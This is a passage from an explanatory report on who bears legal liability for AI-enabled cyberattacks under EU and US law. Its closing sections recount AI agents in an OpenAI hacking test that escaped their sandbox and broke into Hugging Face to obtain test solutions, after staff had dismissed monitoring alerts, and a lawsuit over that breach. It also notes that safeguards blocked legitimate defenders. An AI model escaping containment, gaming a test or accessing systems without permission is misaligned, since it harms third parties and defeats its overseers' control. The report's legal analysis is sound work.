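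The victim must then prove that the defect caused the injury. The developer would reply that the attacker could have used another model, and the criminals behind the Cairn campaign apparently did mix models from two companies. Disclosure could help, since a developer that runs the model on its own servers may have logs of the attacker's prompts and the model's outputs. With an open-weight model, there may be no logs. Under recital 48, the victim can benefit from the presumption for difficult cases without explaining how an AI system works, but must still show that the causal link is likely.

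The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided a year later over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That comparison suits an AI system that goes wrong by itself, but a model that competently carries out a criminal's instructions has not malfunctioned in that way.

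The injured patient therefore has a much simpler claim against the pump's maker, which owes the same amount whether the attacker used an AI model or worked by hand. Under Article 14, the maker could recover some of that amount from the AI developer only if the model was also defective.

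## EU security duties for manufacturers and operators

The Product Liability Directive does not compensate a patient for the mere leak of their records, or a factory for a week of lost production. Three other EU laws apply to attacks that cause such losses. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for vendors, and the NIS2 Directive sets them for many operators. Authorities enforce both mainly through fines, which go to the state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also provides for fines, but it gives people a right to compensation too.

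| Law | Who must comply | Maximum fine for poor security (the higher figure applies) | Compensation under the law itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendors of connected products | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover | No |
| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large operators in listed sectors | At least €10 million or 2% for "essential" organizations, €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones | No |
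| GDPR | Organizations that hold or process personal data | €10 million or 2% for breaking the security rules in Article 32 | Yes |

A fine can protect people even if they receive none of the money. For example, a vendor that thinks it has more than a one in five chance of being caught and fined the maximum €15 million would expect to save money by doing a €3 million audit.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

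The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without national legislation. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027. That date had not changed as of September 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The Act excludes medical devices and cars because they have their own security rules, so it would not cover the infusion pump in the earlier example. It also excludes software that customers only access remotely, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. If clinics use their booking program in a web browser and install nothing, the Act may therefore not cover its vendor, though NIS2 covers cloud providers above a certain size. This distinction is odd, because an SQL injection flaw is equally dangerous in installed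 and remotely accessed software.

Under the Act, a vendor must assess its product's security risks and sell it without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". It must then test the product regularly, repair vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products that people keep for longer, such as routers and operating systems, need longer support. The vendor must tell buyers at the time of purchase when support will end.

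Under the Act, security updates should install automatically by default, with a way to opt out. Products in professional networks are exempt because an unexpected update could interrupt work. Many clinics and factories will therefore still have to install patches themselves.

Products that went on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the vendor later makes a substantial modification. As under the Product Liability Directive, a security patch normally doesn't count as one, but a new feature can, such as one that adds a new place for users to enter data. A vendor that only patches an old program could therefore stay exempt indefinitely. This is a gap because many known classes of flaw are in old code, but few vendors can go for years without adding features.

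The Act's rules for open-source software are much lighter. They don't apply to volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project, or to free software that its makers do not monetize. The Act calls foundations and companies that give such software sustained support "open-source software stewards". They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some attacks, but authorities cannot fine them for any breach of the Act.

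A company that builds open-source code into its product takes on most of the responsibility. It must check the code before using it, repair any vulnerability it finds, tell the maintainers and share the fix with them. This could ease the repair backlog that AI scanning has created for volunteers, at least for code in products sold in the EU.

### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

One part of the Act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, vendors have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using and severe incidents, such as a break-in to the system that sends out their updates. The duty covers products that were already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

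The vendor reports through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, following the steps in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). It sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, a fuller notice within 72 hours and, for a vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available. The vendor must also tell affected users, which makes it hard for an operator to claim later that it did not know.

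The reporting deadline runs from when the vendor becomes aware of the attack, but the reporting platform does not record that time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an unofficial guide. An authority that suspects a late report will need other evidence of when the vendor became aware.

Vendors have to report a flaw only once they have reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. Until then, the hospital software vendor with 5,000 confirmed flaws would have nothing to report. Under the Act, reporting does not by itself increase a vendor's liability. That removes one reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't clearly stop a victim from using the report's contents as evidence.

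It may be some time before anyone can judge whether the system works. ENISA must send its first report on trends in the notifications to a group of national authorities by September 2028, and the European Commission must assess the platform by the same date.

### Which vulnerabilities count as known

The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is the most important rule for old classes of flaw. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions", but it does not define "known".

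A flaw listed in a public database almost certainly counts as known, even if the manufacturer never looked there. Recital 66 describes the EU's vulnerability database as helping manufacturers detect known exploitable vulnerabilities in their products, which would make no sense if a flaw became known only when the manufacturer noticed it.

A flaw the vendor found itself should also count as known. The Commission's March 2026 draft guidance relied on public databases and possibly on non-public information, according to Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*. The final guidance, published in July, covers vendors that discover an exploitable flaw shortly before a release. The law firm Freshfields reports that such vendors may consider a short delay, advice that would be unnecessary if private discoveries did not count. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities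 to refer to it.

The hardest case is a flaw that only an AI scan would have revealed. The wording suggests that such a flaw does not count as known. Elsewhere, the Act requires manufacturers to act when they "know or have reason to believe" that a product breaks the rules, so its drafters knew how to cover what a company ought to have found out, but they did not do so here.

The separate duty to carry out "effective and regular tests" removes most of the advantage this seems to give vendors who never look for flaws. Breaching that duty carries the same maximum fine. An authority could reasonably find a vendor's tests ineffective if they miss SQL injection flaws that a cheap, widely available AI model would have caught.

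| Situation before sale | Is the flaw known? | Other duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public database lists it | Almost certainly | Check components before using them |
| The vendor found it, or a researcher reported it | Very probably | Document and repair it |
| An outsider found it but has not told the vendor | Probably not | Test regularly |
| Nobody has found it, but a cheap scan would | Probably not | Test regularly |

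AI more directly affects what counts as "exploitable". Mythos Preview has written a difficult Linux exploit for under $2,000, which makes it much harder for a vendor to argue that a memory flaw is impractical to exploit because it would take weeks of specialist work. The Act requires vendors to update their risk assessments during the support period, so they cannot rely solely on an old judgment that a flaw was too hard to exploit.

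Suppose the hospital software vendor releases a new version in 2028 with 4,500 of its 5,000 flaws still in it. The ban applies "on the basis of" the vendor's risk assessment, so the vendor could argue that the 3,000 flaws with a 0.01% yearly chance of attack are not usable in practice, but it could not argue this for the other 1,500. For flaws discovered after release, Freshfields notes that the guidance does not require vendors to fix everything immediately or in a set order.

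Vendors of physical devices have a fair complaint that if a researcher finds a flaw in boxed stock, they may be unable to patch it before sale. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE, in *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), asked the Commission to accept good vulnerability handling as a substitute for patching these devices before sale. An update when the buyer first switches on the device would protect most people. Vendors of downloadable software need this exception much less because they can replace the file on their website.

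### Using a breach to prove a defect

A vendor's breach of the Cyber Resilience Act does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. From December 2027, consumer groups will be able to bring collective actions over breaches, but to win damages they will still need to rely on another law that entitles consumers to compensation. The obvious candidate is the Product Liability Directive, which presumes a product is defective if it breaks a safety rule meant to prevent the harm suffered.

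Suppose attackers exploit a buffer overflow in a family's internet-connected heating controller to switch off the heating in January. The pipes burst and do €12,000 of damage. The court orders the vendor to disclose its records, which show that a scan found the flaw three months before the controller went on sale. The family can now argue that the court should presume the controller was defective, because the vendor sold it with a known exploitable vulnerability.

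The Act requires manufacturers to reduce the impact of incidents "including in relation to the health and safety of users", and a house without heat in winter is an obvious danger. The family therefore has a good argument, though no court has yet ruled on it, and the vendor would reply that the Act protects computers and data, not floors. A late report to ENISA or a missing document would help the family much less, because the reporting and documentation rules are not meant to prevent burst pipes.

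If the vendor had never scanned the controller, the family's case would be harder, because the presumption concerns a product that breaks a rule and the duty to test concerns the vendor's conduct. The family would do better to rely on the general requirement that a product have a level of security appropriate to its risks. A controller with a buffer overflow that lets a stranger control a home's heating probably fails that requirement, whether or not the vendor knew about the flaw.

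### The burden on small firms

Small vendors object that compliance will cost them the most relative to their size. If the assessment and paperwork for one product cost €40,000, that would be 4% of annual turnover for a company with €1 million in sales and 0.004% for one with €1 billion. *Guide on vulnerability handling and cyber resilience principles* (2026), written for smaller companies, adds that these companies often have no staff who can follow technical standards or use them to show compliance.

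The limits on fines also favor large companies. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €600 million, since 2.5% of €600 million is €15 million. A company with an annual turnover of €2 million could in theory be fined more than seven times that amount. Authorities have to consider a company's size and keep fines proportionate, so a fine that large is very unlikely.

The Act addresses the objection mainly by reducing paperwork. Small firms can use a simplified form for their technical documents, and assessors must charge them lower fees. Authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline, but can for missing the 72-hour one. Most vendors of any size can assess their own products. Firewalls must have an outside assessor, as must password managers and operating systems if the vendor does not follow recognized standards.

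Small firms get no relief from the security requirements themselves, and they shouldn't, because an SQL injection flaw does the same damage to a clinic whether the vendor has five employees or 5,000. Cheap AI scanning also helps small firms more than most, since few of them could afford expert testing before.

The five-year support period is harder to defend. A company that sells a few hundred copies of a program may have to keep a programmer available long after sales stop. It can save some work by supporting only the latest version, if customers can upgrade for free and without buying new equipment. Governments are supposed to offer training and help with testing "where appropriate", so a small firm in one country may get much more help than a competitor in another.

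### What NIS2 asks of operators

NIS2, adopted in 2022, covers sectors such as energy, health care, banking, transport and public administration. It generally applies to organizations with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and assets both above €10 million, so a clinic with a dozen employees is usually exempt. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into their own laws, and many missed the deadline.

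Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive requires operators to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. These include handling vulnerabilities, preparing backups and considering the security of their suppliers. Before buying a program, a hospital should therefore ask the vendor how it tests its code. Article 23 requires operators to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. Senior managers must approve and supervise the security measures, and they can be liable if the organization breaks these rules.

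Operators deciding which measures are proportionate have to consider the cost of a measure, the likelihood of an incident and its severity. These are the three terms of the Hand formula. When AI makes attacks more likely, operators therefore have to do more to comply with the directive, even if its text stays the same.

NIS2 sets no specific deadline for installing patches. A 2024 regulation requires cloud providers and some other digital businesses to install them within a reasonable time, which leaves the same uncertainty as in American negligence law. Whether a victim can cite a breach of NIS2 in a negligence claim depends on the country.

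### Compensation for stolen data

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone harmed by a violation of the regulation to compensation, including for distress. The usual defendant is the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data, which is normally the operator. A company that hosts the data for the controller is a processor and can be liable for its own failures. A vendor that only sells software for customers to run is usually neither. Clop's theft through MOVEit would therefore have given European victims a claim against the organizations using the program, but probably not against Progress.

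The leading case on hacked data began in Bulgaria. In 2019 attackers broke into the national tax agency's computers, and the personal data of more than six million people appeared online. Several hundred of them sued. One, identified as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) in compensation for the fear that someone might misuse the data for blackmail or worse.

The EU Court of Justice held on December 14, 2023, in case C-340/21, that a successful attack does not by itself prove that an operator's security was inadequate. A judge has to examine the operator's measures and the risks they were meant to address. However, the operator must prove that its measures were appropriate. It also can't escape liability merely because a criminal carried out the attack. If it violated its security duties, it must prove that the violation did not cause the damage.

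The burden of proof matters a lot to a person who does not know how a hospital manages its servers. A hospital that left an SQL injection flaw unpatched for two months would have to persuade the judge that the delay was appropriate. A hospital would have a good chance of showing that its security was appropriate if attackers broke in within hours of the patch's release and it had limited what they could steal.

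The court also held that fear of future misuse can itself be damage if the fear is well founded. This is far more generous than US federal law, under which many victims lose their cases because nobody has misused their data yet. In January 2024, however, the court held that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough, in a case where a German electronics shop had given a customer's papers to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour.

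In November 2024 Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of personal data can be damage even without proof of misuse or fear. The case concerned data that outsiders had collected from Facebook, and the judges suggested about €100 in compensation. That is many times the average per victim in the largest US settlements, but few people will sue over €100 on their own.

The GDPR leaves people without compensation when a vendor's carelessness exposes their data at a careful operator. Suppose thieves use an SQL injection flaw to copy the records of a clinic's 20,000 patients before any patch exists. At €100 each, the patients' claims would be worth €2 million. If the clinic proves that its security was appropriate, it owes them nothing. The patients cannot use Article 82 against the vendor either, because it never handled the data. Unless national negligence law gives them a claim,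 they bear the loss. An authority could fine the vendor up to €15 million for the same flaw, but the patients would have no right to any of that money.

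## Whether an AI developer should pay for attacks by its users

If a thief steals a patient's records through a flaw that a careful clinic could not have patched, the patient may get nothing from the clinic or the vendor. The patient's lawyer may then seek compensation from the company whose AI model the thief used. That company probably has more money than anyone else involved, and it may have charged the thief for the service.

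Business leaders disagreed about whether AI developers are responsible for attacks by their users at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in December 2026. The chief executive of Kraft Heinz wanted outside oversight of AI companies and thought model creators should bear more responsibility, but was unsure who should pay for attacks, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026). The chief executive of UPS stressed that companies also have a duty to protect their own data. UPS holds 70 petabytes of data and has to answer for any breach. A Google representative compared the question to whether computer makers are responsible for crimes that people commit with their machines, according to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026).

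US law is unsettled on whether an AI developer is liable for attacks by its users. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that there may be no clear-cut answer even when the developer's own agents do the hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, lets some victims sue the hacker, but InternetUA notes that it doesn't allow suits over the negligent design of software or hardware. So a victim would normally have to sue the developer for negligence under state law.

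### The argument for liability

The case for making the developer pay rests on five claims:

1. Releasing the model made the attack likelier than it would otherwise have been.
2. The developer could foresee this kind of misuse.
3. The developer could have taken a precaution at reasonable cost.
4. The criminal's decision to attack does not relieve the developer of responsibility.
5. A duty for developers is still worth having, even though vendors and operators could also have prevented the loss.

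### Did the model make a difference?

AI models in general have clearly made attacks more likely. A break-in now costs about $50, and a reporter with no coding experience found a real flaw using two free models. But a court has to decide whether a particular company's model made a difference to a particular attack, which is much harder to show.

The developer will argue that if its model had refused, the attacker would have switched to a competitor's. Suppose criminals use a model in 1,000 break-ins and could have managed 800 of them with another model. The other 200 would not have happened without the developer's model. In a civil case, each victim normally has to show that their own break-in was probably one of those 200, and the chance of that is only one in five. All 1,000 victims could lose their cases, including the 200 who would otherwise have been safe. A regulator with the power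 to fine developers for lacking safeguards would not need to prove that the model caused any particular break-in.

This defense is weak when a developer has a clear lead, because attackers have no equally good alternative, but it gets stronger as competitors catch up. In April 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expected other companies to match Mythos Preview soon, and Chinese open models to do so within a year and a half. Even restricted models can leak. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the US think tank CSIS, mentions reports that people had used Mythos without authorization and suggests that the spread of its abilities may be inevitable.

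Courts should be wary when a developer argues in its defense that the attacker could have used another supervised service. If five developers could each escape liability because the other four were available, none would have a legal reason to turn criminals away. A court could prevent this by asking what the attacker could have done if every developer had taken reasonable care. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded should still count as alternatives, since nobody can withdraw them.

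The victim also has to find out which model the attacker used. Even NorForge, which had access to the Cairn attackers' control panels, could only tentatively identify the models they used. Even if a developer kept logs, the victim needs some reason to suspect that developer before asking a court for the logs. If the attacker bought access from an illegal reseller, the account may be in someone else's name.

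Developers can also object that the flaw already existed. But the theft required both a flaw and someone able to exploit it, so the model can still be a cause. The objection is stronger when the attacker used a recorded vulnerability for which ready-made tools were already circulating, because the same victim might have been hacked anyway.

### Foreseeing crime in general and a particular attack

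Developers can hardly claim to be surprised by these attacks. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 100 companies behind an open letter warning of a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Leading AI companies had pledged in 2023 to test their models for misuse. California and New York now require the largest developers to disclose how they guard against the use of their models in major cyberattacks.

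But almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in some sense. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes email so efficient that a criminal can send malware to far more computers. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that either developer should pay simply because it released a useful tool.

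The victim has a better argument for making the developer pay if the model helped with a recognizable attack, such as when a user names an online shop and asks for control of its server. Even then, the user may be a security tester the shop has hired, so the developer needs some way to tell testers from attackers.

AI developers may give fewer warnings if courts use those warnings as evidence against them. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that few others can discover. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself, as they could with vendors that avoid scanning. Ramakrishnan doesn't think lawsuits alone are enough, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

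### Safeguards and the people they block

A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests and watch accounts for signs of an attack. It can check users' identities before giving them its strongest hacking tools, or give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a programmer checking a product for flaws may type the same request as a thief, so refusing it for both leaves a flaw unrepaired. Google's infrastructure chief said at Reuters NEXT that AI can find and fix flaws faster and help prove mathematically that software is secure.

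Suppose a model's hacking ability prevents $300 million of harm a year by helping defenders, but also enables $60 million a year of crime that would not have happened with other models. Releasing the model would then do far more good than harm.

Now suppose identity checks would cost the developer $4 million and defenders $6 million in delays, but would prevent $30 million of the crime. The checks would prevent three times as much loss as they cost, so under the Hand formula the developer should carry them out. If it doesn't, it should pay for the attacks the checks would have stopped. The benefit to defenders is a good reason to release the model, but it doesn't justify skipping the checks.

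By the same reasoning, a developer should not be liable for rejecting an excessive safeguard. If refusing every security question would prevent $50 million of crime but cost defenders $200 million, the developer should keep answering them. A safeguard can also fail even if nobody was careless, for instance when an attacker gets past a refusal with a newly invented trick.

### When someone else commits the crime

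American courts are reluctant to make people pay for crimes that others commit with their property or products. In *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), North Carolina's highest court rejected a woman's negligence claim against the parents of a man who had shot her with their gun. The court held that possessing something legal but dangerous "does not create automatic liability" when another person uses it in a crime. A 2005 federal statute also protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, but Congress has not given AI developers similar protection.

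The best precedent for victims may be *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003). A man bought a woman's workplace address from an online information broker, went there and killed her. New Hampshire's supreme court held that anyone selling such personal information must take reasonable care, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results of the sale.

The broker sold a stranger information about one particular person. A model that writes a working exploit for a named company's server gives similarly specific help. Explaining how databases work is more like selling a car, and courts have ruled that car dealers do not have to check that customers have driver's licenses.

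Once a court accepts that the developer owed the victim a duty, blaming the criminal is a weak defense, as it is for vendors, because the risk of crime is the reason for having the safeguards. The economic loss rule may be a greater obstacle for the victim, as it is in suits against vendors.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts expand the duty of care to cover some financial and emotional harm. Developers would have to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or serious civil wrongs if a person did them. The main example is a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. The proposal might also cover the Cairn attacks, in which AI agents carried out the break-ins after a short instruction from a person. It would not cover the coding tutor, because the tutor only taught a skill and the student did the hacking.

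Under a California law passed in 2025, defendants cannot avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but they can still blame the person who told it what to do.

### Speech and platform immunity

Developers could also argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output as speech. American courts have held that computer code can be speech, but they still allow some restrictions on what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. An exploit is more like that program than like a book, since its main purpose is to make a computer do something. A general explanation of how buffer overflows work has a much stronger claim to protection.

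Even a book publisher can sometimes be sued over a reader's crime. In 1997 another federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede that.

In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The parties have since agreed to settle, so the court will not make a final ruling on the question.

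Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) describes the long debate over how this applies to social media platforms, which use algorithms to choose which posts people see. Other people write those posts, but when a user asks an AI model for an exploit, the model produces the code. The statute treats anyone partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it, so the developer will have trouble arguing that the exploit came entirely from someone else. Section 230 is a better defense for a website that only hosts other companies' open-weight models.

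### Vendors and operators that could have done more

Probably the best argument against making AI developers pay is that others can prevent most of these losses more cheaply. In the clinic example, the vendor's audit cost far less than the AI developer's safeguard, and ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

This is a good reason to look to the vendor first, but a duty for AI developers would still serve a purpose. Developers know that many organizations run old code with unpatched flaws, and they have to decide what counts as careful given that fact. Their safeguards also cover programs whose vendors have gone out of business.

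At Reuters NEXT, the head of UPS said that a company might once have taken seven days to fix a vulnerability, but that this is now far too long. A developer that gives defenders a new model a month before everyone else gives them time that no vendor or operator could have gained alone. The UPS chief also said that AI labs should share responsibility for security costs with businesses, but that the right arrangement would depend on the situation.

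### Should developers pay even if they were careful?

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a safeguard was missing. Several law professors, including Gabriel Weil, favor strict liability for at least some of the harm from advanced AI. The argument draws on Shavell's distinction between care and activity. Under negligence, a developer with good safeguards pays nothing for the remaining attacks, so it has no financial reason to consider whether to offer the dangerous ability at all. An English judge made a similar argument in 1880, holding that a dangerous machine should be suppressed if its profits cannot cover the damage it does.

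Ramakrishnan replies that developers would have to pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. In the earlier example, the model's hacking ability prevented $300 million of harm and enabled $60 million. If the developer earned only $20 million from that ability, strict liability would lead it to remove the ability, and the public would lose $240 million a year. Identity checks would not change that decision, because the developer would still pay $34 million to earn $20 million.

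Shavell and Weil answer that governments should subsidize activities that benefit other people. But Ramakrishnan points out that a developer could accept a general subsidy and still remove the risky ability. The subsidy would have to reward developers for offering that ability in the right circumstances, and such a subsidy would be extremely hard to administer.

This argument is strong for abilities that help many people who pay little or nothing for them, but weaker for a specialized security model sold to banks and software companies. Those customers know what the model is worth to them, so the developer can charge for much more of the benefit and pay for more of the harm.

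US courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable without legislation. They impose strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the current Restatement, such an activity must pose a high risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Most data thefts cause no physical harm. Known classes of flaw also become much less dangerous when vendors and operators take care, and models that can exploit them are becoming common.

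Another difficulty is that courts have generally applied this doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker, Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use.

A legislature could change all of this, but it would have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares carrying out a long attack on critical infrastructure, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and finding flaws in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to do, which a court would already consider in a negligence case. A legislature could choose a clear cutoff, such as the ability to complete an entire attack without human help, but it would have to keep revising the cutoff as models with that ability became common.

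Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence liability, with some changes. Outsiders may find it expensive to prove what a developer did wrong, so Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions. This would do little for the victims of most hackers, because a model that writes an exploit on request has not obviously malfunctioned. It could help if the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests and the model complied with an obvious one.

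### The AI LEAD Act

Product liability would be another route, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if it doesn't before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

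The bill suits cases where chatbots harm their own users better than it suits hacking. A hacking victim would still have to show that the model was defective, probably by pointing to a reasonable alternative such as the same model with identity checks, so the argument would be much the same as in a negligence case. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability normally depends on commercial sale or distribution, so it may not cover stolen models or many of those that developers give away.

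### How far is an AI model like a computer?

A computer maker usually cannot see what buyers do with its machines or stop a crime in progress. Some AI developers are in much the same position, but others have far more control.

| Precaution | Supervised service | Cyber model for vetted users | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test for hacking ability before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
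| Check who the user is | To some extent | Yes | No |
| Refuse a request | Yes | Yes, but users need help with many risky tasks | Only until someone removes the refusals |
| Stop an attack under way | Yes, if noticed | Yes, if noticed | No |

Google's comparison works badly for a supervised service. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to break into a named online shop, and the agent works on it for 23 hours on the developer's servers. The developer's monitoring system had flagged the account for a similar attack a week earlier, but nobody followed up. The developer had a warning, could have stopped the attack, and supplied the computing power for it, so it should pay at least part of the shop's loss if other careful services would have refused the job. It should not have to pay if the attacker instead split the work into innocent-looking questions across five accounts and no reasonable monitoring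 system would have connected them.

A model limited to vetted users is more like a dangerous product that a shop sells only to suitable customers. Florida's highest court held in 1997 that a shop can be liable for selling a gun to a customer it knows is drunk. Similarly, a developer should be liable if it gives a powerful hacking model to a fake company that a quick check would have exposed. If a real bank passes every check and an employee then uses the model to steal, the bank is usually the better party to sue, because it chose and supervised the employee. The developer also has to protect the model itself from theft, and Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can cover a failure to do so.

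The comparison works best for an open-weight model after its release, when the developer can no longer monitor or stop anyone. But the developer also chose to release the model and cannot undo that, so it has to be careful beforehand. It can test how well the model hacks, including after someone has removed its refusals. It can also warn vendors about the flaws the model finds, and delay the release until they have had time to fix the worst ones.

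Liability is harder to assign when other people modify the model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility may be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, a company that customized the model and the user, and that open models make the division even harder. Some people in the industry, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, think only the makers of specific applications should be liable. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to exempt the original developer, but would not hold the developer strictly liable for other people's changes. In one example, a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The university should be liable, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness.

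By the same reasoning, a person who turns a general model into a hacking tool and sells it to criminals is more to blame than the original developer. But if removing the model's refusals takes an afternoon and people have removed them from every earlier version, the developer should have planned for it.

The strongest claim would be against the first developer to release an open-weight model that can break into ordinary company websites, if it did so without testing the model or warning anyone. Ramakrishnan expects that once such models are widespread, releasing another may often do more good than harm, because defenders and independent safety researchers can use it too. The developer of the tenth such model would therefore have a much better defense, since attackers could already download the other nine.

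## When an AI developer's own agents break in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No criminal had told them to. This makes the victim's case easier in some ways than a case about misuse, because the developer can't blame a criminal or argue that the criminal would have switched to a competitor's model. But hacking laws usually require proof that somebody meant to break in, or at least knew about the break-in, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did.

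### How OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop high-risk attacks, because these would have hidden the models' full ability. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

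The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had several warnings.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in another company's program, and an OpenAI team notices some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of the other company's program, and take it offline |
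| July 7 | Hacking tests resume with new restrictions |
| July 8–9 | Agents get out again, through a different and previously unknown flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Hugging Face had already caught the intruders and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agents they were. The attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents obtained internal credentials and four private code repositories and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site.

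When Hugging Face tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The attack came from OpenAI's own test, for which OpenAI had removed safeguards.

Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, and Google's Gemini reportedly hacked three companies during a test in May (Uren, 2026, *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*).

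### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the first suit on September 29. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST had sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone to do so. Employees or officers allegedly caused the access knowingly or "in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

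The computer-crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for damages, but LASST doesn't own one. So it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private group seek a court order against illegal business practices if the group has suffered a loss. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That time may count as a loss, since California's supreme court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023.

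LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to knowingly access other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It also wants its legal fees, but not damages. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI called the attack a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit". The case was two months old at the end of November, so its claims are still allegations.

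Even a complete victory might change little, because OpenAI could reply that it has never knowingly hacked anyone and so already complies. An order requiring specific precautions, such as live monitoring of every hacking test, would be much more useful.

### California v. OpenAI

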